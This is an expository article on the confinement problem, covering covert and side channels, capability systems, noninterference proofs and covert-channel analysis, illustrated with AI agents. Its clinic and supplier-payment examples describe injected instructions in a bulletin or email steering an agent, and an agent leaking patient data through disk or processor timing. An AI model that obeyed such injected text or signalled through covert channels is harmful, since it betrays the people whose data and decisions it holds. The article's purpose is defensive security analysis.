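# The Confinement Problem and the Covert Influence That Capability Systems Do Not Block

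## The confinement problem, capabilities and what counts as influence

The confinement problem is how to run a program on private data so that it cannot pass the data to anyone but its caller. Butler Lampson named and first analyzed the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), when the typical case was someone else's program on a shared computer. Today the program may be an AI agent with access to a mailbox. Operating systems can handle part of the problem well with a capability system, which lets a program access only the resources to which it holds an unforgeable reference. But programs on the same machine can also affect each other without such references. One can slow another down, fill a disk that both use, or publish a text that the other reads. These effects can carry private data out of a program or let other programs change what it decides.

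### Lampson's note

Lampson's setting has three parties. The customer is a program with private data, the service is another program that the customer calls but does not trust, and the owner is whoever is responsible for the service. Lampson assumed that ordinary access control works, so the service can read only what the customer gives it. The service can still do harm by doing its job badly, though the customer can then use the wrong results as evidence when asking for a refund. It can also leak the customer's data to the owner, usually without leaving any sign.

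Lampson wanted to be able to confine any program, so that it could not leak information. He did not require every program to keep working under confinement, and one that tries to escape may halt. To show how hard confinement is, he listed seven possible leak routes, numbered from 0.

| No. | Route from the service to its owner | Lampson's class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The service keeps the data in its own memory until the owner calls it | Storage |
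| 1 | It writes the data into a permanent file in the owner's directory | Storage |
| 2 | It writes a temporary file and lets the owner read it before the job ends | Storage |
| 3 | It sends a message to one of the owner's processes | Storage |
| 4 | It encodes the data in the bill, of which the owner gets a copy | Legitimate |
| 5 | It opens and closes files, and the owner's process notices which ones are in use | Storage |
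| 6 | It varies its load on the system, and the owner's process watches the system speed up and slow down | Covert |

The first four are plain, and fairly simple techniques close them. The bill is harder to close off because the owner has a right to see it. A fixed format cuts the hidden message to a few bits or tens of bits but can't eliminate it, and if the owner pays for the computing time that the service uses, the amount of time also carries a message. Route 5 turns a file lock into a bit that one program sets and another reads. Route 6 has proved the hardest to close. The signal is faint and other programs disturb it, but information theory supplies codes that get a message through a noisy channel reliably, so the faintness only slows the sender down. Lampson concluded that any nonzero effect of the service on the system's performance, however small, can carry a message.

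In Lampson's classification, storage channels use something the operating system keeps that the service can write and an unconfined program can read. Legitimate channels exist to carry information to the owner but can carry more than they should. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. Millen points out in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that specialists now call storage channels covert too, along with timing channels, and classify Lampson's legitimate channels under information hiding.

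Lampson's remedies start from a program that keeps nothing in memory from one call to the next. Such a program cannot leak if it also calls no other program. Lampson named this rule total isolation and dismissed it as impractical, since it forbids every request to the operating system, and paging and time-slicing involve the operating system even without an explicit request. The milder transitivity rule lets a confined program call another if the customer trusts that program or confines it too. The customer must still trust the operating system, because nobody can confine it.

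Lampson's masking rule requires that the caller determine everything the confined program puts into legitimate and covert channels. This includes the bill, which the customer can write as it would a purchase order: the vendor publishes a price list, the customer computes the total, and the vendor may reject the order. To deserve the trust placed in it, the operating system must then follow the enforcement rule and hold the program to what the caller specified, for instance by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. Steven Lipner's virtual time, from 1975, is a later idea along these lines. Enforcement can be very inefficient, so a customer who can accept some leakage may prefer to bound the capacity of the covert channels, the highest rate at which they carry information reliably.

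Masking and enforcement both depend on someone having found every channel, and Lampson thought a rigorous method for doing so was unlikely in any system of even moderate complexity. He still argued that a trustworthy operating system was possible. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) extends his setting from specified programs to AI agents that learn and act strategically. It says Lampson suspected that guaranteed confinement was routinely impossible, but his text does not quite go that far. The note is more convincing about why his three-page paper mattered. The paper exposed a limit of access control itself, because policing a program's official interfaces is no longer enough once the program may look at confidential data.

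### Capabilities and access control lists

Any system of access control needs a record of who may do what. Textbooks show this record as a table, the access matrix, with a row for every program or user and a column for every resource. A system with access control lists stores the table by column. Each file has a list of the users who may read or write it, and when a program asks for the file by name, the system checks which user the program is running for. A capability system stores the table by row. Dennis and Van Horn, who described the idea in 1966, gave each computation a list of capabilities. Each capability points to one object, such as a segment of memory, and indicates what the computation may do with it. The definition has hardly changed. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) runs teams of AI agents on a small capability-based kernel (the innermost part of an operating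 system) and defines a capability as an unforgeable reference to an object plus the rights to use it.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the choice between rows and columns affects more than how the same entries are stored. Under access control lists, a program needs a file's name to request the file, but the name alone gives it no right to use the file. A capability both identifies the file and permits its use.

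Two Unix commands can make the same copy of a file but need different amounts of access. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two strings to the copying program. To turn them into files, the program must be able to open anything its user might have named, so it runs with access to all the user's files. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files first and passes them to `cat` already open. Miller and Shapiro observe in *Paradigm Regained* that `cat` needs only those two open files. The copy would still succeed if a system took away all of the program's other access.

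Miller and Shapiro also separate permission from authority. Permission is what a program can do directly with the capabilities it holds, while authority is everything it can bring about, including through others. If Alice may read the password file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text, then Bob has authority to read the file without permission. Bob's authority depends on Alice's behavior as well as on permissions, and the system's tables record only the permissions.

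In this theory, even authority covers only overt causation, meaning effects that travel along references under the system's rules. *Paradigm Regained* sets covert and side channels aside in a footnote. Alhindi's kernel, seL4, has machine-checked proofs of integrity and confidentiality, but they don't cover timing channels.

Capability checks also fail to block influence that passes through permitted channels. In Alhindi's main example, a team of agents pays a firm's suppliers, and only the email agent can read the suppliers' messages. If a message hides an instruction, the email agent may repeat it to the agent that checks invoices, which may repeat it to the coordinator. Each step uses a capability that the agent properly holds, so the kernel allows it. The kernel also allows the approval agent to approve a false invoice, because it checks whether the agent may call that function but not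 whether the particular call is right.

### A clinic and its neighbour

In an invented example, a clinic's triage assistant, an AI agent, reads patient records and writes the appointment book. An optimiser, a program from an outside vendor, runs on the same server and plans the use of a building the clinic shares with other tenants. The optimiser holds no capability to the assistant, the records or the appointment book, but it may publish a bulletin, which the assistant reads, and book rooms in the building. The assistant is the local agent, the party whose decisions need protection, and the optimiser is the outside party.

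| | Patient records | Appointment book | Bulletin | Rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | read | write | read | see which are free |
| Optimiser | none | none | write | book |

Each row of this access matrix is one program's list of capabilities, and each column is one resource's access control list. According to the table, the optimiser can neither learn a diagnosis nor move an appointment. However, it shares a processor, memory and a disk with the assistant, and the assistant uses the optimiser's bulletin in its reasoning. The clinic also sees no patients in rooms that the optimiser has booked.

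### Storage and timing, covert and side

The official terms for such paths come from the Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's criteria for trusted computer systems. Its *A Guideline on Covert Channels* defines a covert channel as any channel that a process can exploit to transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. In a storage channel, one process writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a timing channel, one process varies its use of a resource, and another learns something from the resulting change in response time.

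A shared processor is enough for a timing channel. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) describes one on a machine where programs run in turns of up to, say, a tenth of a second. The sender uses one fraction of its turn to signal a 0 and a different fraction to signal a 1. The receiver measures how long it waits for its own turn. If no other programs are running, the receiver decodes every bit correctly for some turn lengths.

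Gligor adds that in theory there is no fundamental distinction between storage and timing channels, and an example from the lectures of UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) supports this. Two virtual machines, a sender and a receiver, share a disk whose arm sweeps across the cylinders and serves requests as it passes. The receiver leaves the arm at cylinder 150. To send a 1, the sender reads from cylinder 140. The receiver then requests cylinders 139 and 161 together and gets 139 first. To send a 0, the sender reads from cylinder 162 instead, and the receiver gets 161 first. The channel uses no clock, so by the usual definition it is a storage channel. But if the receiver timed its two requests instead of noting their order, the same arm movements would make a timing channel. The Davis course therefore counts the order of accesses as a kind of time.

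Covert and side channels differ in the sender's intention. A program that leaks on purpose uses a covert channel. An encryption routine that takes longer for some keys, so that an observer can work out the key, leaks unintentionally through a side channel. If the clinic's assistant loads the server more heavily when a patient has a long history, and the optimiser can detect the difference, that is a side channel. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant time its work to encode a diagnosis, the channel is covert, even though the hardware and the measurement are the same.

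Miller concludes in *A Taxonomy of Security Issues for understanding language-based security and modularity* that imperfect defences work better against side channels than against covert channels, because an accidental sender makes no effort to get through. But a perfect defence, Miller argues, is no easier to build against side channels, because a program might do by accident anything it might do deliberately.

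### What gets out and what gets in

Confidentiality concerns what leaves a protected program, and integrity concerns what enters it. Lampson's note deals only with confidentiality, but Gligor insisted that covert channels also matter to integrity, and gave the example of an accounts program that prints a firm's cheques. A trusted user starts the program, but it contains a Trojan horse, or hidden malicious code, that contacts a less trusted user's process. That user then uses a covert channel to steer the printing. This violates integrity because forbidden input has entered the program, even though no secret has left it.

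Miller argues that a correct program acts only on information that reaches it over overt channels, so one can reason soundly about its integrity while ignoring covert channels. His view is compatible with Gligor's, though they seem opposed, because Gligor's accounts program is corrupt and listens for the signal, while Miller assumes a correct receiver.

The clinic example shows how much the argument depends on that assumption. Suppose the assistant skips any record that takes more than two seconds to load, which is sensible in a busy clinic. The optimiser can now make it skip records by keeping the disk busy. This changes the assistant's decisions even though it isn't monitoring for a signal. In Miller's terms, the clock would have to count as one of the assistant's official inputs. That is reasonable, but it means that anyone relying on his argument must first check how the program uses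 time. The argument gives no protection in the case of the bulletin, because the bulletin is an overt channel.

### Noninterference

A definition that covers all these cases has to refer to effects, whatever mechanism produces them. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines one group of users as noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. The paper models the computer as a state machine that starts in a fixed state. Each command moves the machine to a next state, and each user sees an output that depends on the state. The first group does not interfere with the second if, after every possible history of commands, the second group sees the same outputs whether or not the first group's commands are deleted from that history.

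Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, puts the condition into one line:

```
output(run(s0, α), a) = output(run(s0, purge(α, dom(a))), a)
```

Here s0 is the initial state, α is any sequence of actions, and run(s0, α) is the state that sequence leads to. The next action is a, dom(a) is the security domain that takes it, and the output is what that domain gets back. The function purge removes from α all actions by domains that must not interfere with dom(a). Rushby suggests thinking of a as an experiment that a domain runs to learn something about the history. If every such experiment gives the same output after the full history as after the purged one, no information about the removed actions has reached the domain.

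Suppose the clinic's server has a single disk that either program can fill, and the policy forbids the assistant to interfere with the optimiser:

```
full history:    assistant fills disk; optimiser saves a file  ->  "disk full"
purged history:  optimiser saves a file                        ->  "saved"
```

The outputs differ, so the system violates the policy, and the assistant can send the optimiser one bit about a patient by filling the disk or leaving it alone. With the two names swapped, the example describes an optimiser that can stop the assistant from saving an appointment. The same formula rules out leakage when the outside party is the observer and influence when the local agent is. Goguen and Meseguer call a group isolated when the condition holds in both directions.

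The disk example is realistic. Millen recalls a meeting at MITRE, a US research organisation, where the designer of a secure kernel explained how a process at a high security level could signal to one at a lower level by using up the disk quota. Millen had just proved that this kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, a standard set of rules about who may read and write classified data. The kernel could satisfy the model and still allow the signal because the model governs access to data, which is a weaker requirement than noninterference.

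Because the condition covers every possible history, it can't be established by testing histories one at a time. Rushby proves that three properties of single steps are enough, a version of the unwinding theorem. The proof starts by defining, for each domain, which states look alike to it. First, states that look alike to a domain must give it the same outputs. Second, they must still look alike to it after the same action. Third, an action by another domain that must not interfere with it must leave its view unchanged.

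When one of these properties fails, the failure points to a possible channel. The UC Davis lectures analyze a military design in which a user's command to create an object fails if a secret object of that name already exists. The user cannot see the secret object, so the states with and without it look the same to him until he runs the command. A more privileged program can therefore send him one bit by creating the secret object or not.

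Full noninterference is too strict for the clinic, because the assistant is supposed to read the bulletin. Exempting the publishing command from the purge does not solve this. The purge still removes the steps in which the optimiser drafted the bulletin, so an empty bulletin goes out in the purged history, and the comparison reports a violation where the policy meant to allow a flow. Rushby credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory treatment. Applied to the clinic, it makes the bulletin a separate domain between the two programs and deletes a step of the optimiser only if no action in that domain comes after it. Signals through the disk still count as violations under this version, but the wording of the bulletin does not, whether or not it is honest, and neither do room bookings once the policy lets the assistant see them.

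A proof of noninterference covers only the state and the notion of time in its model. In Rushby's model, a history has an order but no durations, so the model does not distinguish a late answer from a prompt one. The model could include a clock or the contents of the processor's cache, but the proof would then have to cover them. The Davis lecturers consider noninterference usable for storage channels but much harder to apply to timing channels, because the order of events would somehow have to be made an attribute of the objects.

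The names of newer theorems include their limits. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves "termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference" for a small programming language whose programs can call language models, including agents that generate code. The theorem is probabilistic in that it compares how likely the outputs are, which suits programs whose answers vary from run to run. It is also termination-insensitive, which means it does not cover what an observer might learn from whether a program finishes.

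Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged another limit. Their output function contains everything that users learn from the system, but they wrote that users presumably also get information in ways outside the system, which the two did not try to describe. At the clinic, a nurse can learn things by walking around the building, which is outside the system. Suppose the optimiser books room 4, and a nurse who finds the room occupied asks the assistant to move her patient to Thursday. The purge deletes the booking but leaves the nurse's request in the history, as if she would have made it without the booking.

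## Check who can reach what: the capability graph and its limits

Confining a program can start with checking its capabilities, because this part of the problem has a definite answer. The check treats the system as a graph in which each program or resource is a point, and each capability is an arrow from the program that holds it to the thing it refers to. If no path connects the untrusted program to the outside world, no capability can pass between them.

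### Why a closed group stays closed

Suppose a program called Alice holds capabilities to two other programs, Bob and Carol, and Bob holds none to Carol. Alice can give Bob access to Carol by sending Bob a message that contains the capability to Carol. Alice needs the capability to Bob to send that message, so anyone who distrusts Bob can prevent the transfer by not giving Alice that capability. Miller and colleagues conclude that no transfer can connect two objects unless some path already joined them. A group of programs with no connection to the rest of the graph therefore stays cut off even if every program in it is malicious.

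New programs don't change this. In Miller and Shapiro's model, a program that starts another one receives the only reference to it and supplies all the references the new program begins with, so the new program can't reach anything its creator couldn't.

Capabilities can move in either direction along an arrow in the graph. Alice may send Bob a capability in a message, and he may return one in his reply. A first check should therefore count any connection, incoming or outgoing, as a possible path for capabilities.

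If the graph has no path from one party to another, the first can never get a capability to the second; if there is a path, it might, but the programs along the path may never pass anything on. In an example Redell described in 1974, Alice doesn't give Bob a capability to Carol, but to a small program that forwards his messages to Carol until Alice tells it to stop. The graph has a path from Bob through the forwarder to Carol, so from the graph alone we can't rule out that Bob will someday get a capability to Carol herself. Someone who reads the forwarder's few lines of code can rule this out, as long as Carol doesn't hand out capabilities to herself.

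Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed in 1976 that, under some rules for changing permissions, no algorithm can always tell whether a program will ever gain a given right. Miller and Shapiro complain that people often take this result to cover every access-control system, although researchers have proved the question decidable for at least three systems.

### Checking a program before it starts

An untrusted program usually comes from someone else, who may have included capabilities with it. *Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, 1986) describes how a capability operating system, in commercial use since 1983, handled this problem. Suppose one party owns a secret algorithm and a customer owns private data, and neither wants the other to copy what it has. The algorithm's owner builds a factory, a trusted component that produces running copies of one program. Before using the factory,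 the customer has the system check it for holes, meaning capabilities through which the new program could affect something outside. A factory that contains a capability to its owner's supply of storage fails the check, because the program could save a copy of the customer's data there. If the factory passes, the customer gets a copy of the program made from the customer's own storage.

In the KeyKOS patent, *Computer security system*, a capability counts against the factory exactly when it can, directly or indirectly, send data to another protected program or change data there.

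A read-only capability can fail this test. KeyKOS keeps capabilities in containers called nodes, each with sixteen slots. With ordinary read-only access to a node, a program can fetch a read-write capability from a slot and then write through it. The designers therefore added a sense key, which weakens every capability a program fetches through it. A capability to a data page comes out read-only, and a capability to another node comes out as a sense key. EROS, a later redesign of KeyKOS, has a similar device that the University of New South Wales' *Advanced Operating Systems* (2002) lists as "weak capabilities". Such transitively read-only capabilities pass the test because a program that has only these can load its code and look things up in tables, but can't put data anywhere that others can read.

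Read-only capabilities pass the confinement check only if the kernel implements the objects they refer to. Shapiro (2005), in *confinement with endogenous verification*, a mailing-list discussion of EROS, explained that the capabilities EROS treats as transitively read-only all refer to kernel objects, and that a capability to send messages to a process doesn't qualify. When another program implements an object, reading it means sending that program a message. Brunswick, replying in the same discussion (2005), observed that such a program could accept a write labeled as a read. For example, a request to "read" item 1,204 sends the program the number 1,204.

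In EROS the factory is called a constructor. Shapiro (2005), in *The EROS Constructor*, goes through its life:

1. The developer's linker gets an empty constructor from the metaconstructor, a trusted server that every user can call.
2. The linker installs the capabilities that the program will start with, each at a fixed place in the future process.
3. The linker seals the constructor, and from then on nobody can add a capability.
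4. A user finds the constructor in a directory and asks whether a new copy of the program would hold any capability to the outside world apart from those the user supplies.
5. If the answer is no, the user hands over storage and a share of processor time, and the constructor starts the program.

The user gets the answer in step 4 before any process exists, so no private data is at risk yet. The answer is only yes or no, so it doesn't reveal the program's capabilities or code. Shapiro (2006), in *Constructor v. Trivial Confinment*, compares the constructor with a rival proposal in which whoever starts a program may inspect everything in it. He accepts that both methods demonstrate confinement equally well, but the constructor also protects the program from its user, which an electronic wallet needs and a copy-protection scheme can exploit. Customers who may inspect everything they install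 can therefore check the list of capabilities themselves, without a constructor.

Shapiro also describes a softer version, in which the user submits a set of acceptable holes and learns only whether all of the program's holes are in that set. EROS never implemented this version, for patent reasons, and he writes that the team never regretted leaving it out.

The user can rely on the answer only if it comes from a genuine constructor. The user can check this by asking the metaconstructor whether it made the constructor, using a capability provided by the software that set up the account. An attacker who substituted fakes for both the constructor and the metaconstructor could defeat the check. Shapiro thought this would be hard unless the user's command shell was badly written.

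A pass covers only the capabilities the program starts with, and the user can give it more later. The check also doesn't cover a service that is already running. Miller and Shapiro use a calculator as an example. A buyer can see that no wires come out of a calculator in a box, but can't see what else is connected to one on the manufacturer's website.

Shapiro wrote in another message in *confinement with endogenous verification* (2005) that EROS's own programs seldom ran the check. The shell ran it constantly, and because the check is transitive, this covered an entire program. He added that the team had a formal proof of the algorithm and had used model checking on the real code. In his lecture slides from the year before, Shapiro (2004), he wrote that the implementation was not verified and wouldn't be. The proof is good evidence for the design, but the code could still have bugs.

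### Boebert's argument

In 1984 Boebert argued that an unmodified capability machine couldn't enforce the *-property (read "star property"), one of two rules for handling classified data. The *-property lets a program write only at or above its own security level. The other rule lets it read only at or below that level. Together they stop secrets from moving to a lower level.

Boebert's example has two levels. The program Alice and a memory segment called Low are at the lower level, and the program Bob and a segment called High are at the upper one. A trusted component hands out capabilities according to the two rules. Alice may read and write Low and write High, while Bob may read and write High and read Low. As Miller and colleagues retell it, the attack goes like this:

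1. Alice takes her capability to write Low and stores it in the Low segment.
2. Bob reads the Low segment, as he is entitled to, and finds the capability there.
3. Bob reads secret data from High and uses his new capability to write it into Low, where Alice can read it.

The trusted component has followed its rules, yet the secret has still moved to a lower level. The conclusion is correct for the machine Boebert described, but the first two steps work only if a program can put a capability anywhere it can put data. Most capability systems store the two separately. In KeyKOS, for example, a page holds only data (4,096 bytes) and a node holds only capabilities.

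Miller and colleagues therefore split each right in two. The trusted component still follows the two rules for data, but it never lets a program read or write capabilities at another level:

| | Data in Low | Capabilities in Low | Data in High | Capabilities in High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read, write | read, write | write | none |
| Bob | read | none | read, write | read, write |

Alice can still store her capability at the low level, but Bob can't fetch it, so the attack stops at step 2. Shapiro and Weber verified in 2000 that any capability system with separate controls on the two kinds of transfer can enforce both confinement and the *-property.

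Miller and Shapiro's second answer doesn't need separate rights. They put a small program between the two levels that accepts whole numbers from the low side and passes them to the high side. It passes no capabilities in either direction and no data downwards. The graph alone can't guarantee this, since messages to the program could include capabilities, so the guarantee depends on the few lines of code that refuse them.

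Boebert's result still holds wherever a capability is just a string of bits, because a system that can't tell capabilities from ordinary data can't control where they go. In the distributed operating system Amoeba, a capability contains a long random number, and any program that knows the number can use the capability. Shapiro (2005), in *Amoeba's approach to capabilities*, argues that Amoeba's designers considered only how hard the number would be to guess, and overlooked that a program could give its number away on purpose or that a developer could hide one in a program's code before shipping it. Systems that express capabilities as signed certificates, such as SPKI, have the same weakness. It isn't inevitable in password-based systems, since Miller and colleagues mention two whose designers solved this problem.

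Many programs today reach a database or web service with a password or access token. If an AI agent can read the token, it can copy it into an email, and anyone who reads the email then has the same access. The graph therefore needs an arrow for everyone the agent can write to.

### Permission stays put, authority doesn't

Shapiro wrote in his 2005 messages that covert channels make it impossible to confine data absolutely, but that authority, by which he meant capabilities, can be confined. A program can send any bits over a covert channel, but a receiver in a protected system has no operation that turns bits into a capability. Miller and Shapiro also leave covert channels aside, and they further limit their claim to the case where a customer accepts code and starts it in an environment the customer controls.

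The claim about data is sound, but a capability that passes the constructor's check can itself provide a covert channel. Rajunas and colleagues acknowledge that a program might time its access to a shared read-only page to find out whether the page was already in memory. A second program can send it a bit by choosing whether to read that page first, although neither program can write to anything the other reads.

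The claim about authority is true only in a narrow sense, because Shapiro's definition of authority, given in the same message, includes what a program can bring about through others. Suppose a program P may read and change a set of files, and an outsider Q has no capability to them. If the two cooperate over a two-way covert channel, Q can send P the number of a file, and P can read the file and send back its contents. Q can also tell P what to write. Q can then slowly do whatever P can do, but it still has no capability, so checking the graph again would reveal nothing new. At 100 bits a second, sending a file of 2,000 bytes takes under three minutes.

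Q doesn't always need a channel in both directions. An outward channel is enough for P to leak files it chooses, and an inward one is enough for Q to have files changed or deleted. The capability system confines only permission. Miller and Shapiro avoid the contradiction because their definition of authority counts only overt effects, but a person who must keep the files safe has to consider covert effects too.

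Confining permission is still useful. *Confinement with Endogenous Verification* (Brunswick, 2005) quotes Shapiro's point that a proxy's help ends when someone kills the program that holds the capability. A leaked password, by contrast, keeps working after the program that leaked it is gone.

Proxying also needs a holder that cooperates. Wijnen (2005), in *confinement with endogenous verification*, gives the example of an attacker who breaks into his web server. Covert channels won't help the attacker read Wijnen's private files, because the programs with access to those files are still honest and won't send them. Brunswick doubted that this distinction was much use, since bugs such as buffer overflows can turn an honest program into a dishonest one. An honest program can also leak through a side channel without any bug that changes its purpose. Wijnen's argument works for deliberate messages,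 so keeping the number of capability holders small is worthwhile even when covert channels remain open.

### The confused deputy

A program can also act for an outsider unwittingly, through channels that everyone knows about. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also give it the name of a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which the user had no permission to change. The file was in the same system directory, so the compiler was able to overwrite it, and did.

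Hardy found no faulty line in the compiler. It had two sets of rights, its own and the user's, but no way to specify which to use when it opened a file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sets. By then the rule for whether a program could open a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

In a capability system, the compiler holds one capability for the statistics file, and the user passes it another for the debugging output. A user who can't write to the billing file has no capability for it to pass, and typing the file's name has no effect.

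Miller and colleagues give two reasons why this works. The compiler must choose which of its rights to use, so it can keep the one for statistics apart from the one for debugging. That choice isn't enough by itself, because a program that takes a file name and tries each of its rights until one works would still destroy the billing file. Joining the file name to the right to use the file removes that danger, because the program needn't search for a right that works. A badly written program can still misuse a right it holds, but it can't be tricked in this common way.

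### How far a proof can go

The graph test assumes that the kernel has no hidden paths. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues examined that assumption in *seL4* (2013), with a machine-checked proof about the 8,830 lines of C in the seL4 kernel. The proof divides the system into partitions and uses their capabilities to derive which partition may send information to which. In one example, partition 2 can read a page of memory in partition 1, and partition 1 can send notifications to partition 2, so the derived policy allows information to flow only from 1 to 2.

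The theorem states that a partition's contents can depend only on the scheduler and on partitions that the policy allows to influence that partition. This variant of noninterference hides what another partition did but not how many turns it had, because it allows the schedule to be visible to every partition. The proof covers storage channels, including those in the kernel's memory. It models time only as a count of timer ticks, so it doesn't cover how long anything takes between ticks.

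The team proved the property for an abstract description of the kernel, then extended it to the C code using an earlier proof that the code matches the description. This saved a great deal of work. But wherever the description left open a choice that programs could observe, the code's choice might have depended on a secret, so the team had to specify those choices exactly. This took 23 of the about 51 person-months.

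The result assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the code that starts the kernel and about 450 lines of assembly are correct. It applies to a single processor on which devices can't access memory directly, only the timer causes interrupts, and partitions take turns on a fixed schedule. The team had to add that schedule, because seL4's original scheduler didn't isolate programs from each other. It left the rest of the kernel's C code almost unchanged and instead ruled out some uses of its features across partition boundaries:

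| Feature | How it can carry information | What the proof requires |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous messages | The sender waits until the receiver is ready, so information flows back | One-way notifications or shared memory wherever the flow must be one-way |
| Passing capabilities | A partition could gain access that the policy doesn't give it | Transfers only within a partition |
| Deleting a capability | The kernel destroys an object along with the last capability to it, so the effect depends on what other partitions hold | A spare copy of every cross-partition capability, stored where no partition can reach it |
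| Device interrupts | The kernel doesn't isolate one partition's interrupts from another's | Drivers that repeatedly check their devices instead |

Some of these channels surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years, and nobody had explicitly considered the one through deletion. This weakens the earlier argument by Rajunas and colleagues that KeyKOS had no conventional storage channels because its programs share nothing unless someone arranges it. The argument is plausible for files and variables, but programs also share the kernel's own bookkeeping, and seL4's developers noticed a channel there only when they tried to prove that none existed.

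The proof does not cover timing channels through caches, shared devices or the scheduler. In the scheduler, a partition can delay the next one by making a system call just before its turn ends. These channels need separate measures, such as time protection. A storage channel could also remain if the hardware has registers that the model omits and the kernel never clears.

### The clinic's graph

For the clinic, the access matrix from the first section becomes this graph:

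```
patient records  <--reads---  assistant  --reads-->  bulletin   <--writes--  optimiser
appointment book <--writes--  assistant  --reads-->  room list  <--books---  optimiser
```

Two paths join the assistant to the optimiser, so the assistant might be able to pass it information. Whether it can depends on how the bulletin and the room list are provided. If each is a page of data that the kernel manages, and the assistant can only read it, then no capability can cross in either direction and the assistant can't write anything for the optimiser to read. If the vendor serves the bulletin from its own program, every fetch sends the vendor a message, and a corrupted assistant could put a diagnosis into the request. Asking a booking service for an isolation room also discloses something about a patient, even if the assistant isn't corrupted, so the clinic should have the booking program publish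 a page of free rooms for the assistant to read.

The drawing also leaves out the backup program and logger that a real server has, and each may hold capabilities on both sides. The clinic must add them before it can trust a "no". It must also find out whether the assistant opens the patient records with a capability or with a password that it could repeat.

If all of this is in order, information flows through the graph only from the optimiser to the assistant. But the bulletin still gives the optimiser an open channel into the assistant. If a sentence in the bulletin can persuade the assistant to move an appointment, the optimiser has authority over the appointment book without using a covert channel. The assistant is then a confused deputy, and the clinic can apply Hardy's remedy by giving the assistant no standing right to change existing appointments. A nurse who wants a change would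 send a capability for that one appointment with her request. The bulletin is plain data and can't contain such a capability, though its wording might still affect how the assistant uses the nurse's.

To obtain the records, the optimiser would also need a way to receive what the assistant reads. A persuaded assistant could send that information by varying how heavily it uses the disk or the processor, and the graph has no arrow for either channel.

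## List the shared resources that can carry a signal

After confirming that the clinic's capability graph lets information flow only from the optimiser to the assistant, an analyst still has to look for paths the graph doesn't show. These run through resources that both programs use but people don't usually think of as places for data, such as the lock on a file or the free space on a disk.

### A bit made from a file lock

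Route 5 in Lampson's list needs only a file that one program can write and another can read, which the clinic already allows. Some systems prevent programs from reading and writing a file at the same time, so an attempt to open a file fails if another program has it open. The sender opens the file to send a 1 and closes it to send a 0. The receiver then tries to open the file. If the attempt fails, the bit is 1. If it succeeds, the bit is 0, and the receiver closes the file again at once.

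One file isn't enough for a whole message. The receiver couldn't tell one long 1 from two 1s in a row, and it would miss a bit if the operating system didn't run it in time. Lampson therefore used three files, named data, sendclock and receiveclock, and sent each bit like this:

1. The sender sets data to the bit it wants to send, then sets sendclock to 1.
2. The receiver, which has been testing sendclock, finds the 1, reads data and sets receiveclock to 1.
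3. The sender finds receiveclock at 1 and sets sendclock back to 0.
4. The receiver finds sendclock at 0 and sets receiveclock back to 0.
5. The sender finds receiveclock at 0 and starts on the next bit.

Each program waits for the other's signal before continuing, so the scheme works at whatever speed each one runs. Only a third program that opens the same files could garble the message. Gligor points out that the receiver needs no covert way to acknowledge a bit if the system already lets it send messages to the sender, so two files may be enough. At the clinic, the optimiser could acknowledge each bit in the bulletin.

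Lampson also gave a remedy. When someone tries to write to a file that a confined program is reading, the system makes a copy for the confined program to go on reading, so the writer never finds out that the file was in use. He considered such fixes fairly straightforward and thought the main difficulty was identifying every kind of storage that the operating system provides.

### Kemmerer's matrix

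Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), turned this search into a procedure. The analyst draws a table with a row for each attribute of a shared resource and a column for each operation that programs can request. The rows are attributes because two programs may be able to observe different attributes of the same resource. For example, one may learn only whether a file is locked, and another only how large it is. The analyst writes R in a cell if the operation references the attribute, meaning its behavior can depend on the attribute's value, and M if the operation can modify the attribute.

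A channel is possible only if it meets four conditions, which differ slightly for the two types:

| | Storage channel | Timing channel |
|---|---|---|
| Shared attribute | Sender and receiver both have access to it | Sender and receiver both have access to it |
| Sender | Can make the attribute change | Can vary how long the receiver takes to detect a change in it |
| Receiver | Can detect the change | Can read a clock or other time reference, as can the sender |
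| Coordination | The two can start together and keep in step | The two can start together and keep in step |

The table must account for information that passes through several attributes in turn. In Kemmerer's example, a login operation reads the password file and updates a record of the active user, and a second operation reads that record. The record might depend on someone's password, but the second operation's column has no R for the password file. Once the table includes such indirect reads, an analyst looking for storage channels can discard every row that doesn't contain both an R and an M.

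Kemmerer's transitive closure adds the missing R. For each R in the table, the analyst looks for an M in the same row. If there is one, the analyst copies all the Rs from the M's column into the original R's column. The analyst repeats this until the table stops changing. The step is mechanical, and Kemmerer had a Pascal program for it.

It works only if the analyst has marked every attribute that an operation checks. Young, in *Detecting Covert Channels*, a lecture at the University of Texas at Austin, uses a narrower rule for R. His example is an operation that creates a file if no file of that name exists and otherwise does nothing. The file exists afterwards in either case, so the caller learns nothing and Young leaves out the R. Kemmerer would mark the R, since the operation checks whether the file exists, and discard the entry later if it proved useless. Kemmerer's rule takes more work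 but is safer, because the check may affect some other attribute that another program can read.

The analyst then examines each remaining entry and gives one of four verdicts: the two programs already have a legal channel, the receiver learns nothing useful, the sender and receiver are the same program, or the entry is a potential channel. For a small file system with eight operations, Kemmerer had 28 entries to examine and found four potential channels. All four depended on whether a file was open for reading or locked for writing. In one of them, a program that may only read a file opens it, and a program that may only write to the file then can't lock it. This is essentially Lampson's signal, and an analyst who follows the procedure can find it without thinking of it first.

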